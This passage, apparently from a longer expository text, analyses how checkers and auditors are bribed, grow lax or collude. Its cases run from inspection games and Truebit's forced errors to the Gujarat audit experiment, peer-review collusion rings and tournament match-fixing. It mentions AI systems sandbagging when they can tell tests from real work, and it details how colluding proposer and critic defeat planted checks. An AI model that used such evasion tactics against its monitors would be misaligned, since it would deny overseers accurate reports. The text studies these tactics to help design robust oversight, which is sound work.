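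The contractors should also be unable to tell when the audits have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover, facing an opponent who can count the visits. Suppose the company buys one audit for every five programs, and a pair of contractors delivers the programs one after another and can conceal a flaw in any one of them. In the zero-sum version of the model, the company does best to audit the first program with probability 1/9. If it hasn't yet used the audit, it raises the probability to 1/8 for the second program, then to 1/7 and 1/6, and audits the last program for certain. The pair still expects to gain 4.4, because it can safely conceal a flaw after the audit. If the company instead draws lots separately for each program, it pays the same on average and the pair's expected gain falls to zero.

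### When the auditor takes bribes

An auditor who finds the flaw can cost the pair its gain of 10 and its deposit of 40, so the pair would pay up to 50 for the auditor's silence. Larger deposits let the company audit less often, but they also raise the bribe an auditor can demand. Having to pay a bribe still deters concealment somewhat. If auditors settle for 25, concealment earns the pair 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 5 on average, compared with nothing when auditors are honest.

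The company can have somebody else re-examine a share s of the audited programs. Let V be what an auditor loses if this exposes a false report, including any deposit, licence and future work. The auditor will want a bribe of at least sV in advance. The pair will pay at most (1 − s) × 50, because the bribe is wasted if the second check finds the flaw. They cannot agree on a bribe if

s ≥ 50/(50 + V)

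The company has to recheck an auditor's work half the time if the auditor has 50 to lose, and one time in five if the auditor has 200 to lose. In the second case, it re-examines only 4 per cent of all programs, so a second layer of checking can be much cheaper than the first. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same idea to computations by requiring the verifier who settles a dispute to post a bond, which the verifier can lose if somebody challenges a wrong ruling. The last layer needs a checker whom the contractors cannot bribe, however many layers there are.

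### Checkers who never find anything

An honest checker may still not bother to look. If checking a program costs c, a fraction p of programs have flaws, and the checker earns r for each flaw found, checking is worthwhile only if

r ≥ c/p

If the cost of checking, c, is 1, the reward for finding a flaw has to be 5 when one program in five has a flaw, and 1,000 when one in a thousand does. As the system works better, flaws become rarer and checkers have less reason to keep checking. Once they stop, cheating is safe again. *It Takes Two* (2024) states as a theorem that no bounded reward for catching cheating can cover the cost of checking as cheating becomes rare.

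Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. The term comes from work by Luu and colleagues on Ethereum, according to *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020). Miners, the computers that maintain the network, race to add the next block of transactions for a reward. They are also supposed to check each other's blocks, but they earn nothing for checking, and it slows them down in the race. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017), Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the dilemma for a fault that temporarily disrupted Bitcoin in July 2015. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) finds the same problem in schemes for checking that someone trained a machine-learning model as promised.

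The dilemma also weakens a common argument for deposits. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* calculates the expected loss from a wrong result as the probability of a challenge times the deposit, and concludes that honesty is always the better choice. But the probability of a challenge depends on whether anybody is checking. If everyone expects honest results, nobody has a reason to check, and even a large deposit does not deter a cheat who expects no challenge.

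Paying checkers for each check doesn't ensure that they do the work, because the payer cannot see whether they looked. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore conclude that a designer has to pay checkers for the errors they find and make sure that there are errors to find.

### Truebit's forced errors

Truebit is a system that lets people pay strangers to run computations too large for Ethereum itself. A customer posts a task, a lottery picks a solver, and anyone who has put down a deposit can check the answer and challenge it. If someone does, the solver and the challenger narrow their dispute to a single step, and Ethereum's miners run that step.

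About once in a thousand tasks, the rules require the solver to submit a wrong answer. Before learning whether a task is one of these, the solver prepares a right answer and a wrong one and publishes a code for each that fixes the answer without revealing it. A random number then determines which answer the solver must submit. It comes partly from a secret the solver fixed beforehand and partly from the next block the miners add. The solver therefore cannot choose which tasks require a wrong answer, and the checkers learn whether an error was required only after they have decided whether to challenge. The customer still gets the right answer, because the solver must reveal it when somebody catches the error.

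A checker who catches a forced error wins a jackpot. If each check costs 1, the checker's payout must be at least 1,000, because a checker examines a thousand answers on average to find one forced error. The solver gives up the normal fee for that task and claims a share of the jackpot instead. The total payout halves with each additional claimant, to stop one person from claiming under many names. If the solver and one checker both claim, they split half the jackpot, so the full jackpot must be 4,000 for the checker to receive 1,000.

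A donation is supposed to start the fund, and a tax on every task then keeps it going. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate this tax at 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation. Even with the tax, running a task this way could still be cheaper than running it directly on Ethereum, where every miner has to repeat it.

Deposits protect the fund from people who stage errors. If a successful challenge won 1,000 and the deposit were only 10, a solver could submit a wrong answer, challenge it under a second name and gain 990 without doing any useful work. Truebit therefore requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot. When a checker catches an error that the rules did not require, at most half of the solver's deposit goes to the checkers and the rest goes to the fund. A solver and a checker who stage such an error together lose money overall, which solves the problem of planted flaws that large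 rewards created in the software example. Checkers also lose their deposits if they raise false alarms, so challenging every answer is unprofitable.

Teutsch and Reitwießner admit that no penalty can deter everybody, because the value of a wrong answer to somebody outside the system is unknown. They calculate that if each task attracts five honest checkers on average, who choose their tasks at random, a wrong answer escapes them less than 1 per cent of the time. But an attacker could first drive the checkers away by challenging one forced error under a hundred names, which shrinks the jackpot to almost nothing. They answer that checkers should keep choosing tasks at random and go by their expected average income. This requires checkers to stay calm after losing a large prize, which the system cannot enforce.

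### If checkers can recognise the planted errors

Forced errors keep people checking only as long as any answer might contain one. A solver who wants to pass off a wrong answer could publish the secret part of the random number early, proving that no jackpot is at stake. Checkers would then have little reason to examine the answer. Truebit's designers added a penalty after somebody pointed out this attack. If a solver discloses the secret early, the system discards the solver's answer, destroys half of the deposit and pays the other half to whoever reported the disclosure.

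Another attack exploited the second answer that a solver reveals after a forced error. Checkers knew this answer carried no jackpot, so a solver could make both answers wrong and expect no one to check the second. The revised rules make checkers decide which of the two answers to challenge before they know which one the solver has put forward.

Truebit also forbids customers to hire two solvers for one task. If only one of them were forced to submit a wrong answer, anybody could spot the difference and challenge both without doing the computation. The ban protects the jackpot but rules out comparing independent answers, which the cloud contracts relied on. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) instead drops forced errors and jackpots, and has several solvers work on each task. Each solver must submit an answer.

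It also matters who plants the errors. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) discusses networks in which an operator processes transactions in bulk and others check them. If only operators linked to the network's own foundation made deliberate mistakes, checkers might examine only those operators' work. Somebody would also have to cover the deposits those operators lost. The paper instead suggests hiding small rewards that checkers can find only by searching properly, and that pay out even when the work is correct.

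In the software example, the company could add known bugs to some programs before giving them to the critic. The planted bugs would have to resemble real ones in difficulty and style. Otherwise, the critic could collect the rewards for finding them and skip the harder work of looking for real bugs. Tests for sandbagging, discussed in a later section, face a similar problem when an AI system can tell a test from real work.

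Even perfectly disguised planted bugs would not stop a critic from colluding with the proposer. The proposer knows what it wrote, so it can tell the critic which flaw to ignore and which bugs someone else added. The critic can then report every planted bug and still conceal the real flaw. Planted bugs are therefore useful for keeping an honest critic alert and measuring its skill, but they are a poor way to detect collusion between parties who can communicate.

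### Auditing the auditors in Gujarat

A second inspection avoids this difficulty because it checks the report against actual conditions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this approach in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly report from an environmental auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who therefore had good reason to be lenient. Plants that disclosed a price paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, which suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

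The state's pollution regulator had the formal power to strike off an auditor for a false report and void that auditor's reports on other plants, but it considered the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and ran for two years from 2009. The researchers drew lots to put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

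- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate, but the visits were unannounced.
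- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate the auditors' reports there were. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73 per cent just below it. The colleges found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

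The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80 per cent. Some false readings remained, since auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

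Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on reporting, because the estimate has a standard error of 0.10 and a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

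The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in under 10 per cent of cases when its inspectors found a plant exceeding a limit by less than half, and in over 70 per cent when they found more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore put the worst polluters at risk of penalties but gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to change.

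The experiment cannot show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant under the new rules was subject to all four. Testing each part separately would have required a larger sample. The parts also depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will attract business despite the repeat inspections. Without inspections, auditors can keep a higher fee and report as before, or pass some of it back to the plant. Random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

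Accuracy pay was the only part of the new rules that started later than the rest, which gives some indication of its effect. Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution from the start, when the rules set no penalty for inaccuracy. Their readings fell over the first year, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Readings under the old rules showed no such jump. But the researchers didn't assign the timing at random, so this comparison depends on assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed. Comparing the auditors' readings with the colleges' can't isolate the effect of accuracy pay either, because the colleges didn't visit the plants under the old rules until after it had begun.

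Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They warn that the results could fade if the second inspectors began colluding with the auditors, and two years may have been too short to reveal this. Paying auditors for accuracy could also invite collusion if their pay depends on how they rank against each other. Auditors who all understated pollution to the same degree would lose nothing as a group, so a designer copying the scheme would do better to set the required accuracy in advance.

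## Random assignment and repeated encounters

People who expect to deal with each other again can keep a corrupt bargain without a contract, because each would risk losing future favours by breaking it. Auditors and second inspectors in Gujarat might be in this position.

### When a favour is worth repaying

Suppose two contractors review each other's programs every month, and both programs always contain a serious flaw. As in the earlier example, a critic earns 6 (in thousands of dollars) for exposing a flaw, and the critic's silence is worth 11 to the proposer. If the contractors agree to stay silent and both keep the deal, each is 5 better off that month than if both expose the flaws. But a contractor that breaks the deal while the other keeps it gains an extra 6.

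If the critic reports a flaw, its partner can retaliate by exposing every flaw from then on, which costs the critic 5 in each later month. Money due next month is worth less than money today, partly because people are impatient and partly because the relationship may end first. If each month's delay reduces the value by a tenth, the lost favours are worth 5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 today. The critic would give up 45 to gain 6, so it stays silent.

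More generally, let c be what a favour costs the giver and v what it is worth to the receiver. Let m be the chance, in any month, that the company gives one contractor's program to the other, and let β be today's value of a dollar due next month. Doing the favour pays if

m(v − c) · β/(1 − β) ≥ c

The left side is the value of future favours, and the right side is the cost of today's. For a pair that meets every month, the condition simplifies to β ≥ c/v, where c/v is about 0.55 in this example.

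If the company assigns each critic at random from n candidates, m falls to 1/n and the future favours are worth 45/n, so the deal fails once there are eight candidates. More patient contractors value future favours more, so with β at 0.95 the company needs sixteen candidates.

Contractors can get around random assignment by forming a ring. Suppose there are 50 contractors, so each program has 49 possible critics, and eight contractors agree to cover for one another and to shun any member who doesn't. A member's program then goes to another member one time in seven, which is just often enough to sustain the deal. But the members have to tell each other about betrayals, and any of the eight could report the ring.

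Rotation on a fixed schedule delays the next meeting between two contractors. If the same two meet only every sixth month, their future favours are worth 5 × 0.9⁶/(1 − 0.9⁶) = 5.7, which is less than 6. Rotating through six partners is therefore enough here, whereas a lottery needs eight. However, a proposer knows in advance who its next critic will be and has time to arrange a bribe, which requires no future favours. Rotation is most effective when it separates two contractors permanently. If both know which meeting will be their last, neither has a reason to do a favour then, so neither has a reason to do one at the meeting before, and so on back to their first meeting.

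### What anonymity hides

Anonymity makes betrayal harder to punish. If a proposer has only a 10 per cent chance of learning who exposed its flaw, the critic's expected loss from betrayal falls from 45 to 4.5, and the critic gains by betraying even a proposer it meets every month. However, the critic can still reveal its identity when it does a favour, and anonymity prevents outsiders from seeing that it always clears the same contractor.

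Figure skating offers some evidence on which effect is stronger. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Implications for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz found that judges marked athletes from their own country higher than other judges did. Ski-jumping judges tended to compensate for each other's national bias, but skating judges appeared to trade votes. After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge gave which mark, to disrupt such deals.

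In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014), Zitzewitz measured how much a skater benefited from having a compatriot on the panel before and after the reform. This benefit includes both the compatriot judge's own bias and any votes that judge obtained by trading. It rose slightly after the reform. The union changed other rules at the same time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of anonymity, but it gives little reason to expect that secrecy alone will stop judges from trading votes.

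### Rings in academic peer review

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where anonymous reviewers judge anonymous papers. The largest conferences have thousands of reviewers, who bid for the papers they want to review based on titles and abstracts. In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Littman described how groups of authors, known as collusion rings, exploit this system. According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*, he wrote it after three conferences held in 2019 found evidence of such rings.

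Members of a collusion ring submit papers and tell each other the titles, which defeats anonymity. They hide their connections and bid to review each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Those assigned the papers write glowing reviews and may privately lobby the senior reviewers. Littman reports that some sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered, and that some changed their own names in the conference system during discussions, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers. He also describes people whom senior researchers had trapped into colluding, so members may stay in a ring out of fear as well as the hope of favours.

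The rewards of collusion are large because conferences accept only 15 to 25 per cent of papers and academic careers depend on acceptances. Honest review is also so inconsistent that an undeserved acceptance hardly stands out. When a leading conference had two committees judge the same papers in 2014, one committee rejected almost 60 per cent of the papers that the other accepted.

### Capping the chance of a match

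Conferences usually calculate a similarity score for each reviewer and paper, based on the reviewer's past work and bids, and choose the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer who knows this can bid strategically. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, propose choosing probabilities instead. If S_rp is the similarity between reviewer r and paper p, their program finds the probabilities F_rp that maximise

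Σ S_rp F_rp, with F_rp ≤ Q_rp

The organisers set a cap, Q_rp, on the probability that reviewer r is assigned to paper p. Each paper must get its full number of reviewers, and no reviewer may get too many papers. Once the probabilities are chosen within these limits, a lottery draws an assignment that respects both the probabilities and the workloads. With three reviewers per paper and a cap of 50 per cent, every paper has at least six possible reviewers.

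They tested this on data from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference with 911 papers, and treated 2,435 people as possible reviewers. A cap of 50 per cent kept 90.8 per cent of the highest possible similarity score, though the quality of the reviews may not fall by the same proportion as the score.

In a simulated attack, a reviewer bid for one target paper and declared no interest in any other. Bidding this way guaranteed the paper to the reviewer whose past work made them the eighth-best match, who never got it without bidding. Even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The cap limited every attacker's chance of getting the paper to 50 per cent, whether they wanted to help a friend or sink a rival's paper (known as torpedo reviewing).

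Two colluders on a panel of three can outvote an honest reviewer, so organisers may also want to keep close associates off the same paper. Finding the best assignment is computationally hard if organisers can impose arbitrary limits on pairs of reviewers, but easy if they divide reviewers into groups, such as universities, and assign at most one reviewer from each group to a paper. With groups of 15, this restriction did not reduce similarity any further in the ICLR data.

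A cap reduces the chance of a match at a single conference, but colluders can try again. A pair that reaches the 50 per cent cap at three conferences has an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one match. The method also does not prevent reviewers from making a deal after the conference has assigned them to each other's papers.

### Excluding review cycles

A conference can prevent review cycles of length two by forbidding two authors from reviewing each other's papers. In a cycle of length three, Ann reviews Bob's paper, Bob reviews Carl's and Carl reviews Ann's. Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2021), in *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible*, found that ordinary assignments contain many review cycles. In simulations with 900 ICLR papers and half as many reviewers, 32 per cent of reviewers and 15 per cent of papers belonged to a cycle of length two. These cycles give reviewers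 an opportunity to collude but don't show that anyone did.

Excluding cycles of length two lowered total similarity by at most 0.8 per cent on average. Finding the best cycle-free assignment is computationally hard, but a quick approximate method excluded all cycles of up to four reviewers and lowered total similarity by about 3.3 per cent on average. The evidence comes from a single conference. Its real reviewers were unknown, so Boehmer and colleagues drew reviewers from the paper authors.

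They also prove when a cycle-free assignment must exist. A conference with 9,251 papers can always exclude cycles of length two if nobody submits more than ten papers, no paper has more than ten authors and nobody has a conflict of interest with more than 700 papers. Under the same assumptions, their formula guarantees that cycles of length three can be excluded too only if the conference has at least about 460,000 papers. In practice, their method worked far beyond these limits.

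Recruiting more reviewers may not help. When the added reviewers were also authors, the share of papers in cycles rose because more papers had an author who could trade favours. A ring can also evade the ban on cycles by having one more member than the longest forbidden cycle, or by returning a favour at a different conference.

### Collusion between strangers

Some reviewers now offer on public social media to bid for a stranger's paper if the stranger bids for theirs. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, ask why such deals don't collapse despite three problems. One reviewer has to reveal a paper first, which gives a stranger evidence to report. Neither can see whether the other has bid. And a colluder who is assigned the partner's paper takes on effort and risk by reviewing it dishonestly but gains nothing, because the partner decides separately how to review the colluder's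 paper.

Suppose a favourable review gains its recipient 100 points and loses its writer 35 in effort and risk. If both write one, each gains 65. If only one does, the writer loses 35 and the other gains 100. Each therefore does better by reviewing honestly, whatever the other does, and raising the value of publication doesn't change this. In a single encounter, each can foresee that the other will review honestly, so neither should bid, reveal a paper or answer the advertisement.

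Xing and Brian argue that repetition keeps the deals alive. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, major deadlines are two to three months apart, and online groups remember who failed to return a favour. In their model, collusion can last if the weight δ that colluders put on the next round is at least

δ* = (dπ + e)/b + s/(ρb)

Here b is the value of a favourable review, d is the chance that the conference detects a dishonest review, π is the penalty, and e is the extra effort of writing the dishonest review. The loss from using up a bid is s, and ρ is the chance that the bid leads to the assignment. For example, if b = 100, d = 2 per cent, π = 500, e = 25, s = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 + 0.04 = 0.39. If a language model or the paper's own authors write the review, e can fall to nearly zero, which lowers the threshold to about 0.14.

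The same formula gives the detection rate above which collusion would end. With δ at 0.85 and their other default values, Xing and Brian put this rate, d*, at 11.3 per cent of dishonest reviews. This depends heavily on their assumption that the penalty is five times the value of a favourable review. If the penalty only equalled that value, the rate would have to be about 57 per cent. In a simulated population of 20,000 people, collusion broke down at 7.9 per cent, because colluders competed for the same papers and became easier to spot as their numbers grew.

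### How well detectors work

Xing and Brian also simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, 5 per cent of whom colluded. They set four kinds of detector to flag no more than about 5 per cent of honest reviewers, and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged reviewers who really are colluders, and recall is the share of colluders that the detector flags. The formula is

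F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

No detector scored above 0.322. The best one looked for reviewers who had bid on each other's papers, and it reached that score when the colluders hid their corrupt bids among ordinary ones. About half of the reviewers it flagged were colluders, but it missed more than three-quarters of the colluders. The ordinary bids helped the detector, because reviewers who bid more often also created more mutual bids by accident.

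The detector scored above 0.322 against simple pairs under other conditions. Its score rose to 0.567 when it was allowed to flag up to 10 per cent of honest reviewers, and to 0.416 at the original setting when the colluders used heavier camouflage. But no detector exceeded 0.228 at any setting tested against colluders who combined camouflage with both rings and inflated similarity scores.

A simple pair of colluders raised each member's chance of acceptance only from 25 to 28.2 per cent. When colluders combined all three tactics, they displaced 70 honest papers, yet the average quality of accepted papers fell by 0.002 standard deviations. The displaced papers and their replacements were close to the borderline, so a conference that monitored only average quality would not notice the collusion. All these results come from a simulation, because no conference publishes the bids and assignments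 needed to check them.

### When colluders cannot check on each other

In the same simulation, banning cycles of length two reduced the success rate of simple corrupt bids only from 31 to 26 per cent. Most pairs never got each other's papers at the same conference, so the ban did not affect them. One-way favours were enough for partners who expected to meet again. Capping the probability of each match at 35 per cent did more, reducing the success rate of colluders who combined all three tactics from 67 to 31 per cent while keeping 96.8 per cent of the similarity.

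Xing and Brian argue that random assignment also stops colluders from policing each other. A colluder whose partner is never assigned their paper can't tell whether the partner was unlucky or never bid. They can end the deal after a set number of misses in a row, but a low limit punishes unlucky partners and a high one lets partners collect favours without bidding.

Without the cap, a loyal partner has a 33 per cent chance of missing each time. A limit of three misses keeps the chance of dropping such a partner below 10 per cent, and a limit of up to five still deters cheating. With the cap, the chance of a miss rises to 69 per cent. The limit then has to be at least seven to protect loyal partners but at most five to deter cheating, so no limit does both. Xing and Brian therefore recommend that conferences announce the cap, so that colluders know a miss does not prove that a partner cheated.

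The argument is plausible, but its conclusion depends on the numbers assumed. Colluders who accept a 16 per cent risk of dropping a loyal partner can use a limit of five. If δ is 0.9 instead of 0.85, limits of seven and eight work. Partners might also send each other screenshots of their bids, though a cheating partner could fake them.

The formula for δ* doesn't fully reflect this uncertainty, because its proof assumes that a partner who fails to bid is caught immediately. The proof also compares expected gains and losses before the conference assigns the papers. A colluder who already has the partner's paper bears the full loss from doing the favour, while future favours still depend on chance. Applying the condition from the start of this section after assignment, with the losses implied by Xing and Brian's figures, raises the required δ from 0.38 to 0.46 without the cap and from 0.41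 to 0.66 with it. Random assignment may therefore deter colluders more than their formula suggests, although both new thresholds remain below the δ of 0.85 they assume.

### When competitors choose the winner

Reviewers who compete for the same prize have a reason to mark each other down even without colluding. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys ways to prevent this. Suppose Ann nominates Bob and Carl for a single prize, and Bob nominates Carl. If Carl honestly nominates Bob, the two men tie with two nominations each, but if Carl nominates nobody, he wins.

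A rule is impartial if no participant's report can affect that participant's own chance of winning. One impartial rule splits the participants into two groups, fixes the number of prizes for each group in advance and has each group judge only the other. Participants then gain nothing by marking down the people they judge, because those people compete for different prizes.

Partitioning doesn't stop friends in different groups from promoting each other. Olckers and Walsh point out that most models assume people care only about their own chances, but they report a study in which entrepreneurs competing for loans favoured friends and family.

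Alon and colleagues proved in 2011 that a rule that also resists deals between participants can do little better than a lottery. Such a rule is group-proof, meaning that no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. If ten people compete for one prize and nobody nominates anybody, at least two of them, say Ann and Bob, each have at most a 1/9 chance of winning. Otherwise, at least nine people would each have more than a 1/9 chance, and the total would exceed 1.

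If Ann and Bob could both raise their chances by nominating each other, they could profit by doing so dishonestly. Under a group-proof rule, at least one of them, say Bob, must therefore gain nothing, so his chance stays at 1/9 or less. Whom Bob nominates cannot affect his own chance, because the rule must also prevent him from gaining by lying alone. So if Ann honestly nominates Bob and nobody else receives a nomination, his chance of winning is still at most 1/9, compared with 1/10 if the winner were drawn by lot.

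The proof covers rules that rely only on the participants' nominations. A designer who can pay participants or check their reports has other ways to deter a deal. She can also put friends in the same group so that they never judge each other, but only if she knows about the connection, which she won't if they were strangers who met online the week before.

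## Losing on purpose in tournaments and open disputes

Members of a collusion ring help each other by writing favourable reviews. In a tournament, a participant can similarly help an ally by deliberately losing a match.

Suppose several contractors have each written a program for the same job, and the company will buy only one. The manager has every pair of contractors debate whose program is better, then picks a winner from the results. A contractor that is unlikely to win could deliberately lose its debate to a partner in exchange for a share of the partner's profit.

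### Three guarantees that conflict

A tournament rule turns the results of all the matches into a probability of winning for each participant. Researchers usually want it to guarantee that:

- a participant that beats everybody else wins for certain (Condorcet consistency);
- no participant can raise its own chance of winning by losing a match (monotonicity);
- no group can raise its combined chance of winning by fixing the matches among its members.

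At the 2012 Olympics, four women's doubles badminton pairs tried to lose group matches to get an easier draw. The tournament lacked monotonicity, meaning that a pair could improve its prospects by losing. This can happen when a tournament has a qualifying stage, which the next section discusses.

A tournament rule can easily make match-fixing pointless if it doesn't have to guarantee that an undefeated participant wins. Schvartzman (2024), in *Can algorithms make tournament cheating obsolete?*, gives the example of a rule that adds the same amount to a participant's chance of winning the tournament for each match won. If four contractors compete for a job by debating each other once, there are six debates, and each win adds 1/6. Throwing a debate moves 1/6 from one colluding partner to the other, so their combined chance stays the same. But a contractor that wins all three of its debates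 has only a 50 per cent chance of getting the job.

No rule can both reward every undefeated participant and make match-fixing pointless. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016) prove this with three participants in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*. Suppose Ann beats Bob, Bob beats Carl and Carl beats Ann. Let a, b and c be their chances of winning under whatever rule the organiser chooses, so that a + b + c = 1.

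Any two of them can make one of the pair undefeated. Carl can lose to Ann, who has already beaten Bob. Ann can lose to Bob, who has already beaten Carl, and Bob can lose to Carl, who has already beaten Ann. The undefeated participant then wins for certain, so the pair's combined chance rises to 1. The three possible gains are

1 − (a + c), 1 − (a + b) and 1 − (b + c)

They add up to 3 − 2(a + b + c) = 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. The proof also covers larger tournaments, because the organiser can add any number of participants who lose to all three.

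### Drawing the bracket at random

Schneider and colleagues also found a rule under which no pair can raise its combined chance of winning by more than 1/3. The organiser draws a knockout bracket at random and uses the recorded results to decide each match. With Ann, Bob and Carl, one player goes straight to the final and meets the winner of the match between the other two. The player who goes straight to the final wins. For example, if Ann does, Bob beats Carl and then loses to her. Each player therefore has a 1/3 chance of winning, and a pair that fixes its match raises its combined chance from 2/3 to 1.

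The gain is never larger because throwing a match helps in at most a third of brackets. A contractor that could beat its partner helps the pair by losing only if the two meet and the contractor would otherwise have lost to somebody else later. In any such bracket, at least one later rival on the contractor's path could beat it. If the partner's section of the bracket is swapped with that of the last such rival, the contractor loses to the rival before it can meet the partner. If the contractor's own section is swapped with the rival's instead, the contractor can meet the partner only after the partner has beaten the rival, and it would then win the tournament without any fixing. With some further rearranging, every bracket in which the fix helps corresponds to two in which it doesn't, and no two helpful brackets share a counterpart.

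This protection works only if the participants don't know the bracket when they play. If Bob and Carl know that Ann has the free pass, they also know that neither can win honestly. Bob can then deliberately lose to Carl, who goes on to beat Ann, and the pair's chance of winning rises from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend releasing the bracket as late as possible.

Giving the prize to whoever wins the most matches is much worse. If 21 contractors each win ten of their twenty debates, then however the company breaks ties, some pair has a combined chance of at most 2/21 of getting the job. If the winner of the debate between those two loses it on purpose instead, the other finishes with eleven wins and gets the job.

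Even a gain of 1/3 can be tempting. If the job is worth $30,000, the pair gains $10,000 on average. If the company detects one fix in ten, it needs a penalty of $100,000 to remove that gain. Schneider and colleagues also point out that no tournament rule can stop participants from losing matches to win bets.

Larger groups can gain more than pairs. Suppose five contractors stand in a circle and each beats the next two. Each contractor has lost only to the two before it, so if those two agree to lose to it, it becomes undefeated and certain to win. Each contractor belongs to three of the five such groups of three, so a group's chance of winning without collusion averages 3/5. At least one group can therefore gain 2/5 or more. Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup (2024), in *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three*, constructed a rule that limits the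 gain to 1/2 for groups of three and 1/3 for pairs. When nobody is undefeated but somebody is close, the rule gives most of the probability to the few participants whom match-fixing could help most. Nobody knows whether a better rule could lower the limit for groups of three to 2/5.

### When participants want to win themselves

These results assume that a pair cares only about its combined chance of winning. That fits two e-sports teams with the same sponsor, an example from *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (2021). It fits less well for two contractors with different owners, who would have to share the profit secretly. The winner may refuse to pay, the organiser may punish them, and the loser's reputation may suffer.

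Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024), in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, represent these obstacles with a number λ. A participant throws a match only if its partner's chance of winning rises by more than 1 + λ times the drop in its own chance. In the random-bracket example, Carl gives up 1/3 and Ann gains 2/3, so throwing the match is worthwhile only if λ is below 1. They prove that if λ is below 1, no rule that rewards every undefeated participant can prevent all such deals. At λ = 1, they found rules by computer that prevent them for up to six participants, and they conjecture that such rules exist for any number.

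The waste in secret bribes, also written λ earlier, has the same effect. The software example put it at 0.25, which is too low for any of these rules to prevent match-fixing.

Most rules require a much higher λ. Suppose the strongest of 100 contractors loses only to a weak contractor that everybody else beats. If the company draws lots among all 100 whenever nobody is undefeated, the weak contractor gives up only a 1 per cent chance of winning by deliberately losing to the strong one, whose chance rises by 99 percentage points. Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, designed the first rule that prevents such deals at a fixed λ, however many participants there are. It counts a participant's wins and also the wins of those it has beaten. The weak contractor therefore gets a real chance of the prize by beating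 the strongest one, and would lose that chance by throwing the match.

Their rule requires a λ of 11. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026) reduced this to 2 by adding a bonus for beating somebody who has lost only once. Under the new rule, two participants do not benefit from fixing their match if each values its own victory at least three times as much as its partner's. Schvartzman suggests that such selfishness may explain why match-fixing is rare in major competitions, although nobody has measured λ there.

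### Settling a dispute with one honest party

A thrown match changes who gets the prize. In a dispute about facts, a thrown match can also make a true claim look false.

Ethereum settles factual disputes of this kind over computations too large to run on the network itself. An operator runs the computation elsewhere and publishes only the result. Anyone who disagrees has a limited time, usually a week, to post a deposit and a different result. If nobody does, the published result stands. Otherwise, the network has to decide between the results without repeating the whole computation.

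Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed a method for this called refereed delegation, which narrows a dispute to a single step, as Truebit does. Suppose a program adds up eight invoices of $5 each. An honest party says the total is $40 and a dishonest one says $45. The referee asks both for the running total after four invoices. If their answers match, the error comes later, and if they differ, it comes in the first four. After three such questions, only one addition is in dispute, and the referee does it. A computation of ten billion steps takes 34 questions.

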